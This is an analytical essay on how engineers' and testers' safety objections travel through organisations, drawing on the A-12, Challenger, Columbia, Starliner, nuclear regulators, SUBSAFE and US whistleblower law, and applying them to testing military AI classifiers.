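In March 1990 another Pentagon analyst, Gary Christle, found after two days of study that the A-12 would cost $1 billion more than planned, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. His findings reached John Betti, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, who didn't find them credible and didn't pass them on to Cheney. On 26 April Cheney told Congress that the programme would stay within its ceiling. Five weeks later, according to GAO's *Navy's A-12 Avenger*, the contractors told the Navy that the programme would exceed the ceiling.

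The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that Betti should have made the Navy or the contractors show what was wrong with Christle's data or method, instead of accepting their general assurances (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Betti resigned within days of the inspector general's testimony to Congress (Abba, *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, 2026). The inspector general's principle is a good basis for a duty to answer, under which anyone who rejects a calculation would have to identify the mistake in it.

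Under the opposite principle, an objector must prove the danger. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* reports that during the shuttle's last flight, managers wanted engineers to produce evidence that the foam strike had made it unsafe, rather than evidence that it was still safe. The Chinook's testers faced a similar demand over software they couldn't check. When evidence is scarce, the side that has to prove its case usually loses, so a weapon tends to go ahead if the tester must prove danger and to wait for more trials if the programme office must prove safety.

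Making the programme prove safety every time has drawbacks. Nobody can prove that a complex weapon is free of faults, so an army that demanded such proof would field no complex weapons. A workable rule would set the standard of evidence in advance and make it stricter for hazards that could kill people.

### Secrecy between experts

The A-12 was a "special access" programme, so even people with high clearances needed specific permission to learn about it. Tom Hafer, a Pentagon budget analyst, sent the programme office about six pages of questions. He could read the answers only in the office, without taking notes. D'Angelo had orders not to discuss the data with him. When he told her how late and expensive he thought the aircraft would be, she nodded slightly, which he took as agreement.

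Secrecy also interrupted routine reporting. According to Aviation Week (1990), Navy headquarters didn't get its usual performance report on the A-12 because the computer program that prepared it ran on a mainframe that wasn't cleared for the project. There was good reason to hide a new stealth bomber from the Soviet Union, but the secrecy also meant that experts who could have confirmed one another's doubts had to work them out separately.

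Experts can become isolated even when nothing is classified. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the sociologist Diane Vaughan sees "structural secrecy", meaning poor communication between the layers of an organisation, as part of the cause of both shuttle disasters. The Ajax programme had the same problem between its scientists and the officer in charge.

### Why people keep quiet

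Some objections never enter the chain because people are reluctant to pass on bad news. Psychologists call this the "MUM effect", after work by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser in 1970. Their experiment was designed to rule out obvious motives such as fear of punishment or an existing relationship with the recipient, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. Participants were less willing to give a person called Glen a message if it contained bad news rather than good. But all except one passed on the message once Glen prompted them, according to a student's summary, Vaswani (2014), in *Behaviour Change*. If that is right, a general could draw out objections by asking at every briefing whether anyone disputes the risk grade, and then asking to see their figures, which is the step that Vines missed.

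Fear of an angry boss only partly explains why people hold back bad news. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders sent on more of the cards with good news than with bad news, except in Madrid, but they made no such distinction when it was unimportant. A later experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, compared contact in person, by text message and by email. People were most reluctant to share news when it was bad, whichever channel the recipient had used, and the results were consistent with a private fear of upsetting the recipient. People might therefore not report safety concerns even if they have an online form for doing so.

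Work adds further reasons for silence. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees, all of them part-time business students. Thirty-four could remember at least one important issue that they had felt unable to raise with a boss. They gave these reasons, among others:

| Reason | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short service or low rank | 32.5% |
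| Fear that others would see them as a complainer or troublemaker | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |

Punishment ranks fairly low among these reasons, so a rule against reprisal would not address most of them. A duty to answer would address the belief that speaking up is pointless, at least if the answers were serious. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A manager who hears no concerns from ten engineers may therefore be wrong to conclude that all ten are content.

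The sample was small, came from one university's business classes and contained no weapons testers, whose job is to report bad news. The interviews also asked whether people had ever kept quiet, not how often. But NYU Stern describes other research that supports the broad finding: an experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, linked silence to feeling powerless. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* also reports a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to speak openly.

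Milliken and colleagues' interviewees most often avoided raising the performance of a colleague or boss. Some could discuss particular tasks but not wider problems in the organisation. A tester may therefore readily report a fault in a classifier but be very reluctant to tell a general that the programme manager has ignored the report. D'Angelo did complain to her supervisor several times, but as far as she could tell nothing happened.

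### A model of reviewers who make mistakes

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. In their model, two fallible reviewers judge a proposal. Both must accept it in a "hierarchy", while one acceptance is enough in a "polyarchy", because a proposal that one reviewer rejects goes to the other.

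If two reviewers each independently accept a proposal with probability p, a hierarchy, which needs both to accept, approves it with probability p², and a polyarchy, which needs only one, approves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p), whether the proposal is good or bad. Sah and Stiglitz had investments in mind, but the same calculation applies to a tester's objection, which a reviewer "accepts" by passing it on. Suppose each reviewer passes on a valid objection with probability 0.8 and an unfounded one with probability 0.3. A hierarchy then lets through 64% of valid objections and 9% of unfounded ones, compared with 96% and 51% for a polyarchy.

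The difference between the two structures, 2p(1 − p), is the chance that the reviewers disagree, so the choice depends on whether an objection that splits them is worth pursuing. If one objection in ten is valid, 3.2% of all objections are valid and split the reviewers (0.1 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2), while 37.8% are unfounded and split them (0.9 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Pursuing every split objection makes sense if missing a real danger is more than about 12 times as bad as chasing a false alarm. Losing a friendly helicopter is easily that much worse than losing a week of an engineer's time, but a loose panel may not be.

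Military chains are often longer. The next table extends the example to five reviewers in a row, then adds a panel that any tester can approach directly. The panel upholds 70% of valid objections and 10% of unfounded ones. The last two columns are based on 200 hypothetical objections, 20 of them valid. All the probabilities are invented.

| Route | Valid objections that get through | Unfounded ones that get through | Out of 20 valid | Out of 180 unfounded |
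|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 16 | 54 |
| Chain of five | 33% | 0.2% | 7 | 0 or 1 |
| Panel alone | 70% | 10% | 14 | 18 |
| Chain and panel | 80% | 10% | 16 | 18 |

The chain's figures are 0.8⁵ (about 33%) and 0.3⁵ (about 0.2%). The first figure means that the chain blocks about 67% of valid objections. The panel misses 30% of those, so about 20% of all valid objections fail by both routes.

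The chain of five looks excellent to the official, because nearly every objection that arrives is valid and the official never hears about the other 13 real dangers. Adding the panel alerts the official to nine more real dangers, but also lets through 18 more false alarms. Part of the benefit comes from the panel judging objections better than an ordinary reviewer does. If it judged no better, 87% of valid objections would reach the official, but so would 54 of the unfounded ones.

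The panel could reduce its false alarms by requiring more of its members to agree. But Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), points out that a committee requiring wider agreement accepts fewer bad proposals but also rejects more good ones.

The model leaves out some things that matter in practice. A real reviewer can pass on a weakened version of an objection instead of just saying yes or no, and may see the same proposal more than once. The Ajax scientists, for example, raised concerns about vibration for years. Repeating an objection improves the odds that it gets through, although a tester who keeps raising the same danger may get a reputation as a nuisance.

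### When reviewers share information or incentives

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all five read the same one-page summary and judge it the same way, they either all pass an objection or all block it. The chain then lets through 80% of valid objections and 30% of unfounded ones, just as a single reviewer would. This is better for the tester than the 33% of valid objections that pass when reviewers err independently, but the official is relying on five signatures that provide no more checking than one.

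Shared incentives do more damage because they can make every reviewer less willing to pass on bad news. If a common delivery date lowered each of the five reviewers' probability of passing on a valid objection from 0.8 to 0.6, only 8% of valid objections would reach the top. A shared interest in getting the right answer would have the opposite effect. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers in a hierarchy can be more lenient because someone else will check the proposals they accept. A reviewer who thinks this way sends a doubtful objection upwards. If all five reviewers passed on valid objections with probability 0.95, 77% would reach the top without any panel.

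The panel also needs its own information. If it saw only the programme office's summary, it might uphold 20% of valid objections instead of 70%, and the combined figure would fall from 80% to 46%. A tester should therefore be able to send the panel the original report and data, because without them it may repeat the chain's mistakes.

### When filtering is the right choice

Senior officials can't read everything. Sah (1991) stresses in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that people can extract only part of the useful information available to them, and that decisions have to be timely. Suppose an acquisition executive has 30 programmes, each with 200 technical concerns a year. At 20 minutes per concern, reading them all would take 2,000 hours, a full working year.

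The panel's value also depends on how many objections the official has time to study. In the example, the chain and panel together send the official 34 objections, 16 of them valid. An official who has time for only 14, picked at random, can expect to find six or seven real dangers. That is about as many as the chain of five delivered by itself, so adding the direct route would be no improvement.

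Most concerns should also be settled at lower levels, where staff can fix the problem themselves. An engineer, for example, can replace a faulty sensor in an afternoon. Filtering works well when the lower-level reviewer understands the problem and has no strong stake in dismissing it, and when a wrong decision would be easy to reverse. A misaligned menu on a targeting screen meets those conditions, but a dispute over whether the gun will fire at friendly helicopters doesn't, because the programme office's deadline gives it a stake in dismissing the concern and nobody can reverse a shoot-down.

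An organisation could check how well its filter works by having outside engineers re-examine 50 randomly chosen blocked objections each year. In the example with the chain of five, about 7% of the blocked objections were valid, so the sample would probably contain three or four real dangers. Finding one of them might justify the cost, and officials could use the count to decide whether the filter was too strict.

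## What does a formal route for technical dissent look like?

A formal route for technical dissent is a set procedure for taking an engineer's disagreement with a safety decision to someone more senior. NASA and two American nuclear agencies have written procedures for this, and the US Navy gives engineers outside its programme offices authority over submarine safety. NASA's rules require a manager who rejects a formal dissent to explain why to the person who raised it, a duty missing from the Pentagon rules described earlier.

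### What the shuttle engineers lacked

Seven astronauts died when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch below 12°C. The engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. NASA's booster managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and sent NASA a written recommendation to launch, which didn't mention that the engineers still objected. The shuttle took off at about 2°C, and hot gas burned through a joint.

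The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger space shuttle accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch hadn't known that engineers had advised against it and still opposed it. The engineers had argued their case on a conference call, but no rule required anyone to escalate the disagreement above the managers on the call.

In January 2003, film of the space shuttle Columbia's launch showed foam hitting the left wing, and engineers wanted the military to photograph any damage in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures. The manager in charge of the flight team asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures and couldn't find anyone, so NASA cancelled a request that the military had begun to act on. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an angry email about the refusal but never sent it because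 he didn't want to bypass his superiors. The board later judged that a second shuttle might have rescued the crew if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

A right to appeal is of limited use to an evaluator who still needs evidence and has no power to obtain it. The Columbia engineers didn't yet know how bad the shuttle's damage was, and the managers they might have had to contradict controlled the means of finding out. A tester who wants 40 more trials of a drone is in the same position when the programme office controls the range. The Challenger engineers, by contrast, already had a firm recommendation and needed it to reach the most senior decision-makers.

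### An authority outside the programme

Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the Columbia board, described NASA's safety organisation in 2003 as "on paper, perfect", but told Congress that it had too few people to have any influence. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that he also thought NASA's engineering specialists might be too closely tied to the shuttle programme to judge it independently.

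Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's Administrator, disagreed with Gehman about whether responsibility was unclear. In an exchange published by SpaceRef, a space news site, he said two named officials signed to certify that each shuttle was ready to fly. He accepted that NASA had to look at the quality of the advice those officials received. His answer illustrates how a signature can settle who is responsible without showing whether that person heard the objections.

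The board wanted an engineering authority that would control technical requirements "and all waivers to them". Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A team from NASA's safety advisory panel had reached a similar conclusion before the board reported. According to testimony on SpaceRef, the team wanted to transfer the power to waive safety requirements from programme managers, who traditionally held it, to an independent safety organisation.

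NASA first tried a system of "warrants" for engineers independent of the programmes' authority and funding. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a set of slides for engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, NASA later replaced the warrants with an arrangement closer to the one Goddard already used. Technical authority now passes down from the Administrator in three separate lines, for engineering, safety and health.

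NASA appoints and pays its technical authorities separately from its programmes. Under its governance directive (NASA, 2023), a programme manager remains responsible for safety but can't accept a safety risk alone. The relevant technical authorities must formally agree that the risk is acceptable, and so must the people who will be exposed to it, or their representatives.

Under MIL-STD-882, an acquisition official can accept a serious risk once the users' representative concurs. If the army followed NASA's rule for the counter-drone gun, an engineer with no stake in the delivery date would also have to agree. According to an older NASA document, *Waiver FAQs*, when a programme asks for relief from a requirement that a technical authority has set, the authority's answer is binding. The programme can accept it, appeal or withdraw the request.

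Engineering authority is less separate from project management at the lowest level. At Goddard, a project's lead systems engineer holds that authority and works with the project manager every day. The engineer will understand the design better than anyone at headquarters, but may find it harder to oppose a colleague. The route for escalating dissent is partly meant to address this.

### How a dissent moves through NASA

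At NASA, a disagreement counts as a formal dissent only if the objector has sound reasons and thinks the matter is important enough for higher management to decide. Someone can dislike a decision and still support it. An older NASA presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, gives "I can live with it" as an example of an objection that doesn't qualify.

The procedure then works like this:

1. The objector asks for the dissent to go on record and for the formal process to resolve it.
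2. Both sides set down the facts they agree on, followed by their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present these together to the next level of management in each line of authority involved.
4. If the objector is dissatisfied with the outcome, or with how managers handled the dissent, they can appeal one level at a time as far as the Administrator. The director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing.
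5. A manager who rejects the dissent must explain the decision to the objector and to the people higher up.

The joint statement of facts could be the most useful step for a weapons tester. In the dispute over the counter-drone gun, it would show that both sides agree the classifier completed 1,000 trials without an error, but disagree about how many friendly aircraft each gun would meet in its lifetime. A general who saw that on one page could ask the air staff for flight records, which might settle the argument without another trial.

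NASA also helps the objector, so a junior engineer doesn't have to build the whole case alone. According to Hyde and colleagues, technical authorities should seek out people who may disagree with a decision and try to resolve the matter before anyone files a dissent. They should also help the project manager understand the objector's reasons. Once someone has filed, the technical authorities guide that person through the process, make sure the necessary data are available and see that the outcome is properly documented.

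A formal route for dissent can also benefit project managers. The Goddard slides describe the problem of "churn", the disruption caused by arguments that never end. According to the slides, the most common form is a dispute that continues after a programme has accepted a risk, because nobody has filed a dissent to force a resolution.

The procedure in NASA's directive has gaps. It calls for a "timely" decision but sets no deadline. It requires an explanation but doesn't require it to be in writing, and it doesn't stop work during an appeal. An engineer who objects the night before a launch would need somebody senior who was willing to hear the case at once.

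### What changed at NASA in 2026

On 22 May 2026 NASA (2026) announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer. Under the 2023 directive, engineering authority passes from the Administrator to the associate administrator and then to the chief engineer. An engineer who lost an argument with the chief engineer could previously appeal to the associate administrator. With Kshatriya in both jobs, the engineer would have to go to the Administrator for a fresh judgement.

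Under the same announcement, the directorates that run NASA's missions now report directly to the Administrator instead of the associate administrator. This could make the chief engineer more independent, because he no longer supervises the people whose schedules he might have to disrupt. NASA says the double role protects "autonomy in critical engineering decisions". But the Administrator now directly supervises both the missions and the chief engineer, and the reorganisation was meant to deliver missions faster.

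NASA's interim rules for spaceflight projects also have a section on formal dissent. The agency extended the rules' expiry date to 31 January 2026 while a new edition awaited approval.

### Did the procedure help on Starliner?

Five thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed in June 2024 as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts on board. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing staff then argued about whether the astronauts could safely return to Earth in it.

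NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people for a February 2026 report on Boeing's Starliner capsule. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One person compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) adds that witnesses described yelling, ignored objections and people berating safety engineers with their microphones muted. NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

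All this happened even though NASA had a dissent procedure and banned retribution. Neither The Space Review nor Astronomy mentions anyone using the formal route. People may have been afraid to use it, or may have seen little point when senior managers were already hearing the argument in meetings.

The cautious side eventually prevailed, and NASA brought the capsule back empty in September 2024. A thruster in the crew module failed during the return. If the one remaining backup had failed too, anyone on board would have died.

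The decision to launch is more troubling, because NASA had accepted the risk of thruster trouble without resolving signs that the thrusters could overheat. The investigators partly blamed NASA's hands-off approach to Boeing, which had left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft. A dissent procedure can't help much if nobody on the buyer's side knows enough to object. An army that buys an AI model without access to its training data or detailed test results has the same weakness.

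### The nuclear regulator's two routes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power stations, has separate procedures for objections before and after a decision. It expects employees to discuss differing views with their supervisor first, which should settle most of them. If that fails, an employee can use the non-concurrence process while a document is still in draft. Once the NRC has taken a position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion on a technical, legal or policy question.

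A non-concurrence has the advantage of coming when changes are easy to make. The later route is more elaborate. A panel examines the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides, and the objector can appeal. In July 2023 the NRC revised the rules to add a quicker process called "rapid resolution", new timeliness goals and a meeting at the start of an appeal (NRC, 2023). It also allowed deputy heads of offices and regions to make the decisions. This gives the agency more decision-makers to choose from, although a deputy may find it awkward to overturn something their own director approved.

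A case at the Columbia nuclear power station in Washington State shows how thorough a panel can be. The station had illegally shipped radioactive waste, and NRC inspectors accepted its owner's review of how far the underlying problem extended. An objector thought that review was too narrow. The panel examined each objection and interviewed the leader of a special inspection, who agreed that other deficiencies had contributed, including poor procedures and inaccurate radiation surveys. The panel upheld this objection, writing in NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) that it "could not understand the rationale" for accepting the owner's review.

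The Palo Verde power station in Arizona is a less encouraging case. One of the two emergency diesel generators for a reactor exploded during a test. The station's licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one generator, but the repair would take much longer. The station's owner asked for 21 days and then 62, and the NRC approved both requests. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), a critical account published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that NRC staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals.

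By then the approvals were in force. A panel that took more than two months would have reported after the longer permission had expired, when the risk had already been taken. Lochbaum's subtitle, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong", expresses his complaint that an objector can win the technical argument without changing the decision.

### Nuclear weapons and submarines

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for America's nuclear weapons, sets out its procedure in *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues Involving Environmental, Safety, and Health* (2011), an order amended in 2016. Employees must first try to resolve a technical problem through routine processes. If that fails and the problem could significantly affect safety, health or the environment, the department asks them to consider filing a differing professional opinion. In December 2025 its website still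 directed staff to the order.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, has additional guidance. NNSA's *Differing Professional Opinions (DPO) Process* allows the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security to assign a "final decision manager" for each case. The manager can be someone who had no part in the disputed decision, but the head of the weapons organisation makes the choice. The department still has a formal route for dissent despite the secrecy of its work.

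The Navy's arrangement relies less on individual objections. In April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy responded with the SUBSAFE programme, which covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface if it floods. Engineers outside the programme office set the technical requirements. Certifying a submarine requires documents showing that each relevant part meets those requirements, even if the certifier trusts the shipyard.

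The Columbia board used SUBSAFE as one of its examples when it looked for a model for NASA. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office set SUBSAFE's technical requirements, described the programme to Congress in October 2003 (Sullivan, 2003). His office was part of Naval Sea Systems Command, which also builds and maintains ships, so it was independent of the programme managers but not of the Navy.

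SUBSAFE staff had yearly training that reminded them of the Thresher. By 2003 the Navy hadn't lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. The USS Scorpion, lost in 1968, wasn't certified. Better designs and more experience probably contributed to the record too. SUBSAFE also deals with a narrow set of dangers that engineers understand well, which makes it easier to say in advance what counts as proof.

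### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Who can use it | When | Who decides | What the objector can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA formal dissent | Anyone, regardless of seniority | After a decision | Successive levels of management, up to the Administrator | Reasons for a rejection, and further appeals |
| NRC non-concurrence | Employees | While a document is in draft | NRC managers | Consideration before the document is final |
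| NRC differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | After the NRC takes a position | A senior manager | A panel's written report, a decision and an appeal |
| Department of Energy differing professional opinion | Employees | After routine processes fail | A final decision manager | A decision from someone assigned to the case |
| Navy SUBSAFE | Engineers with technical authority | Before certification | Those engineers, on technical requirements | Power to insist on the requirement |

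NASA has the clearest duty to explain why it rejected an objection, but the NRC has a better way to check one, because a panel can interview people and record its findings. At both agencies, a decision can take effect before the objector has finished arguing against it. The Navy's engineers need a right to object much less, because the submarine isn't certified until they are satisfied. But a junior engineer who disagreed with the technical authority itself would still need some way to appeal.

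### Do people use these routes, and do they trust them?

Formal objections are rare. The scale on the NRC's chart of non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 stops at 25 a year, and the agency had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 employees, so there was less than one filing a year for every hundred people. Informal discussion may resolve nearly everything, or people may keep quiet for the reasons described in the previous section. The number of filings doesn't show which.

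It can't show how many objections succeed either. NASA's older presentation refers to "numerous examples" in which dissent led to changes, which is encouraging but doesn't establish how often that happens. Success is also hard to define. The panel on the Washington power station upheld a point about the owner's review, but an objector may care more about whether the NRC then changed anything.

The NRC's procedure has been reviewed repeatedly. The agency's inspector general audited an earlier version in 2000 (NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*). In March 2001 the agency set up a panel, which included a union representative, to judge how well the process worked. A later review collected staff concerns and drafted recommendations to address the most common ones. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on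 Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a June 2025 workshop where former commissioners, senior leaders and staff were still discussing how to improve the process after its 2023 revision.

That history shows an agency willing to examine its own procedure, but also one that hasn't found a lasting solution. At NASA, a management council decided in 2018 that it needed to communicate the path for escalating dissent, so some staff may not have known how to use it. NASA also forbids retribution. But a ban on punishment is hard to apply to what happened during Starliner, where the harm was shouting and contempt instead of a demotion. (The law on reprisal comes in the next section.)

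Critics reasonably worry that a formal route can make matters worse. Managers can cite the procedure as proof that they welcome dissent, then file each objection and carry on as before. After an accident, they can ask why nobody used the procedure. NASA warned staff in a presentation that a dissent "is a big deal!" This may discourage trivial complaints, but it may also frighten off someone with a serious one.

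A rejected objection can still have an effect if someone has to answer it properly. A manager who would accept a vague reassurance in a meeting may hesitate to sign it when a panel has identified the mistake. The record also helps the next evaluator who sees the same fault. Both effects depend on the quality of the answer, which an agency could check with a yearly sample like the one suggested in the previous section. The agency could also compare objectors' promotions over a few years with those of similar colleagues.

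### What would work for military AI?

Defence AI programmes could adopt several features with little change. Testers and the programme office could write a joint statement of facts, as at NASA. The rules could require an engineer whose pay and promotion don't depend on the programme to agree before anyone accepts a serious risk. They could also require anyone who rejects an objection to give written reasons, and allow the tester to appeal.

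Classified data would slow down a formal route for dissent, but the nuclear weapons programme shows that one can exist in secret work. The military could clear a small group of reviewers in advance, so that nobody had to wait months for permission to see the evidence. If the reason for rejecting an objection came from intelligence that the tester couldn't read, a cleared reviewer could confirm that the reason existed and was relevant. Reviewers would also need the original test data, for the reasons given earlier.

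Frequent updates are a harder problem. If developers change a model every month and an appeal takes three months, the final decision will concern a version that nobody uses any more. The NRC's separation of draft and final decisions suggests one solution, which is to let a tester object before each release and keep the previous version in service for the week or two that a decision takes. This is often easier with software than with a vehicle, because the old version already exists. A commander who needs the new version immediately, for example because an enemy has learned how to fool the old one, should be able to release it by giving written reasons.

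The objection should also be recorded against the hazard rather than the software version, so that a developer cannot close it by releasing an update. SUBSAFE's requirement for documented proof would help, since someone would have to show that the current version no longer had the fault. Such proof is harder to produce for many uses of AI because nobody has agreed on a tolerable error rate, whereas submarine engineers can test a pipe against a known pressure. A technical authority for AI would have to set error limits before it could enforce them.

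When an outside company supplies the system, its own evaluators may be the first to notice a fault, so they need the right to file an objection, as contractors have at the NRC. The military also needs a way to make the company supply evidence and answer questions. The Department of Energy writes some safety obligations into its contracts. These obligations bind the contractor until the contract ends or is amended, even if the department cancels the directive they came from. A similar clause in an AI contract would protect the dissent procedure from a change of policy at the Pentagon.

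### One concern, from tester to decision

The following invented example uses the opening section's model, which mistakes fuel lorries for missile launchers on wet roads. It assumes that an army has adopted the features above.

The supplier delivers version 14 of the model. A tester finds six errors in 1,200 sightings on wet roads, or one in 200. The programme office's figure is two in 40,000, or one in 20,000. The tester refuses to concur with the release, so version 13, which passed the same wet-road test, stays in use.

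By Wednesday the two sides have written their joint statement. In writing it, they found that only 200 of the office's 40,000 sightings were on wet roads, and that both errors were among them. The office's own data therefore suggest an error rate of about one in 100 on wet roads. Neither side had miscalculated. The office now argues that the region is dry for most of the year and that version 14 finds camouflaged launchers that version 13 misses.

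On Friday an engineer outside the programme refuses to accept the risk on wet roads. The office appeals, and three cleared reviewers, one nominated by the tester, examine the footage. The supplier tells them its training images included very few lorries in the rain. The reviewers recommend releasing version 14 with a control that switches off its recommendations on wet roads. The tester disagrees and wants to hold back the whole release, because the control might not recognise a wet road in poor light.

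Ten days after the first objection, the acquisition executive approves the release with the control. In her written reply, she explains that troops are being hit by launchers that version 13 can't find, and she limits version 14 to daylight use until the tester has checked the control at dusk. The tester could appeal again but decides to run the dusk trials.

A month later the supplier sends version 15 and reports that it has fixed the fault. The objection is still open, so the control stays on until the model labels 600 wet-road sightings in a row without an error. A model that still made one error in 200 would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.995^600). On the 412th sighting, version 15 labels a milk tanker as a missile launcher.

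## Can an evaluator go outside the chain of command?

An American evaluator can take a safety concern to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and several laws forbid reprisal against anyone who does so. Their protection depends on whether the evaluator is a soldier, a civil servant or a contractor's employee, and it may not cover a technical disagreement that falls short of evidence of a serious danger. Most of these laws also address only the reprisal, so a tester who lost a job for criticising a counter-drone gun's classifier could win the job back while the gun stayed in service with the same classifier.

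### A route that comes with an answer

Civilian employees have one outside route that carries something close to a duty to answer. They can send a disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency outside the Pentagon that also investigates reprisals. Under section 1213 of title 5 of the US Code, the Special Counsel has 45 days to judge whether the disclosure probably shows lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or another listed wrong. If the Special Counsel judges that it does, the head of the department must investigate and report back in writing, normally within 60 days. The employee can comment on the report, which then goes to the President and Congress.

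Under this procedure, the tester of the counter-drone gun would get a written account of what the department had checked and what it intended to do. But the department investigates itself, and although the Special Counsel can call its report unreasonable, it can't order any change to the gun. Only current and former civilian employees and job applicants have a right to this procedure, so a soldier or a contractor's engineer with the same evidence has no such right.

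An inspector general may investigate a hazard but generally doesn't have to, and a member of Congress can ignore an evaluator's letter. When Congress takes an interest, it can get results that a tester can't. After Colonel Burton complained about the Bradley, Congress obtained an outside audit and new evidence from the Pentagon.

### Which law protects whom

| Group | Main law | Protected disclosures | Proof of reprisal | Remedy |
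|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service members | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Any lawful communication to Congress or an inspector general; evidence of serious wrongdoing or danger to some others, including the chain of command | More likely than not, the communication led to the punishment | The service can correct the person's record and discipline the offender |
| Civilian employees | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger | The disclosure contributed to the punishment; the employer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | An employment board can restore the job and lost pay |
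| Defence contractors' employees | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | A similar list, mostly tied to a defence contract | The same | The department can order reinstatement and back pay; the employee can later sue |
| Holders of security clearances | 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | Lawful disclosures to certain officials, including inspectors general | The disclosure contributed to the loss of clearance, but the agency's view of the security threat gets great weight | The agency can restore the clearance, and a panel of inspectors general can review the case |

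The last row overlaps with the others because most people who test weapons hold a clearance, and losing it usually means losing the job. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, the board that hears civilian employees' cases hasn't been able to judge whether an agency was right to revoke a clearance, so the separate law is important.

The service members' law is the broadest about who may speak. The U.S. Code's *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions* also covers people who are still preparing a complaint and people whose superiors wrongly suspect them of making one. A commander can break this law just by stopping a soldier from contacting Congress, even if nobody is punished. *Restriction and Whistleblower Reprisal*, an older guide from the Pentagon's inspector general, requires proof of such a restriction by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more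 likely than not. The U.S. Code also makes deliberate retaliation a crime under military law, but this offence applies only to people subject to that law, which civilian programme managers usually aren't.

The U.S. Code's *Contractor employees*, the law for contractors, also covers subcontractors and people working under personal services contracts. An AI company's evaluator could use it if the company sacked them for warning the programme office about a dangerous fault. A parallel law, the U.S. Code's *Pilot program for enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal* (2025), covers federal contractors more generally. Contractors who serve intelligence agencies come under different rules.

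These remedies are slow. GAO reported in 2015 that the Pentagon inspector general's investigations of military reprisal had taken an average of 526 days, nearly three times the department's limit of 180. In that time, a developer who retrains a model every month could release 17 new versions. In 2019, GAO found that about 85% of the office's investigations into reprisal and senior officials' misconduct had overrun their targets in the previous financial year. The office may have become faster or slower since then.

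### When does a disagreement count as a danger?

Civilian employees' protection doesn't cover a communication about a lawful policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication shows one of the listed wrongs. Accepting a risk under MIL-STD-882 is such a decision, because the rules give an official discretion to sign. A civilian tester who writes that the programme office should have graded the gun's risk as "high" has only expressed disagreement. To be protected, the tester has to show a reasonable belief that the decision creates a substantial and specific danger.

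In a 2010 case about the head of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the potential harm was. A warning that neural networks behave unpredictably would probably fail by these criteria, since it identifies no particular harm. A better letter would state that the Army plans to put the gun at a named base next month, that about 100 friendly helicopters will pass each gun over its lifetime, and that the tests can't rule out a 26% chance of a shoot-down. The tester needs only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

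Even with that letter, the programme office could call the danger speculative, because the 26% is an upper bound. A legal test based on likelihood is hard to apply to software with a rare but deadly fault, particularly when the dispute is over how likely the fault is.

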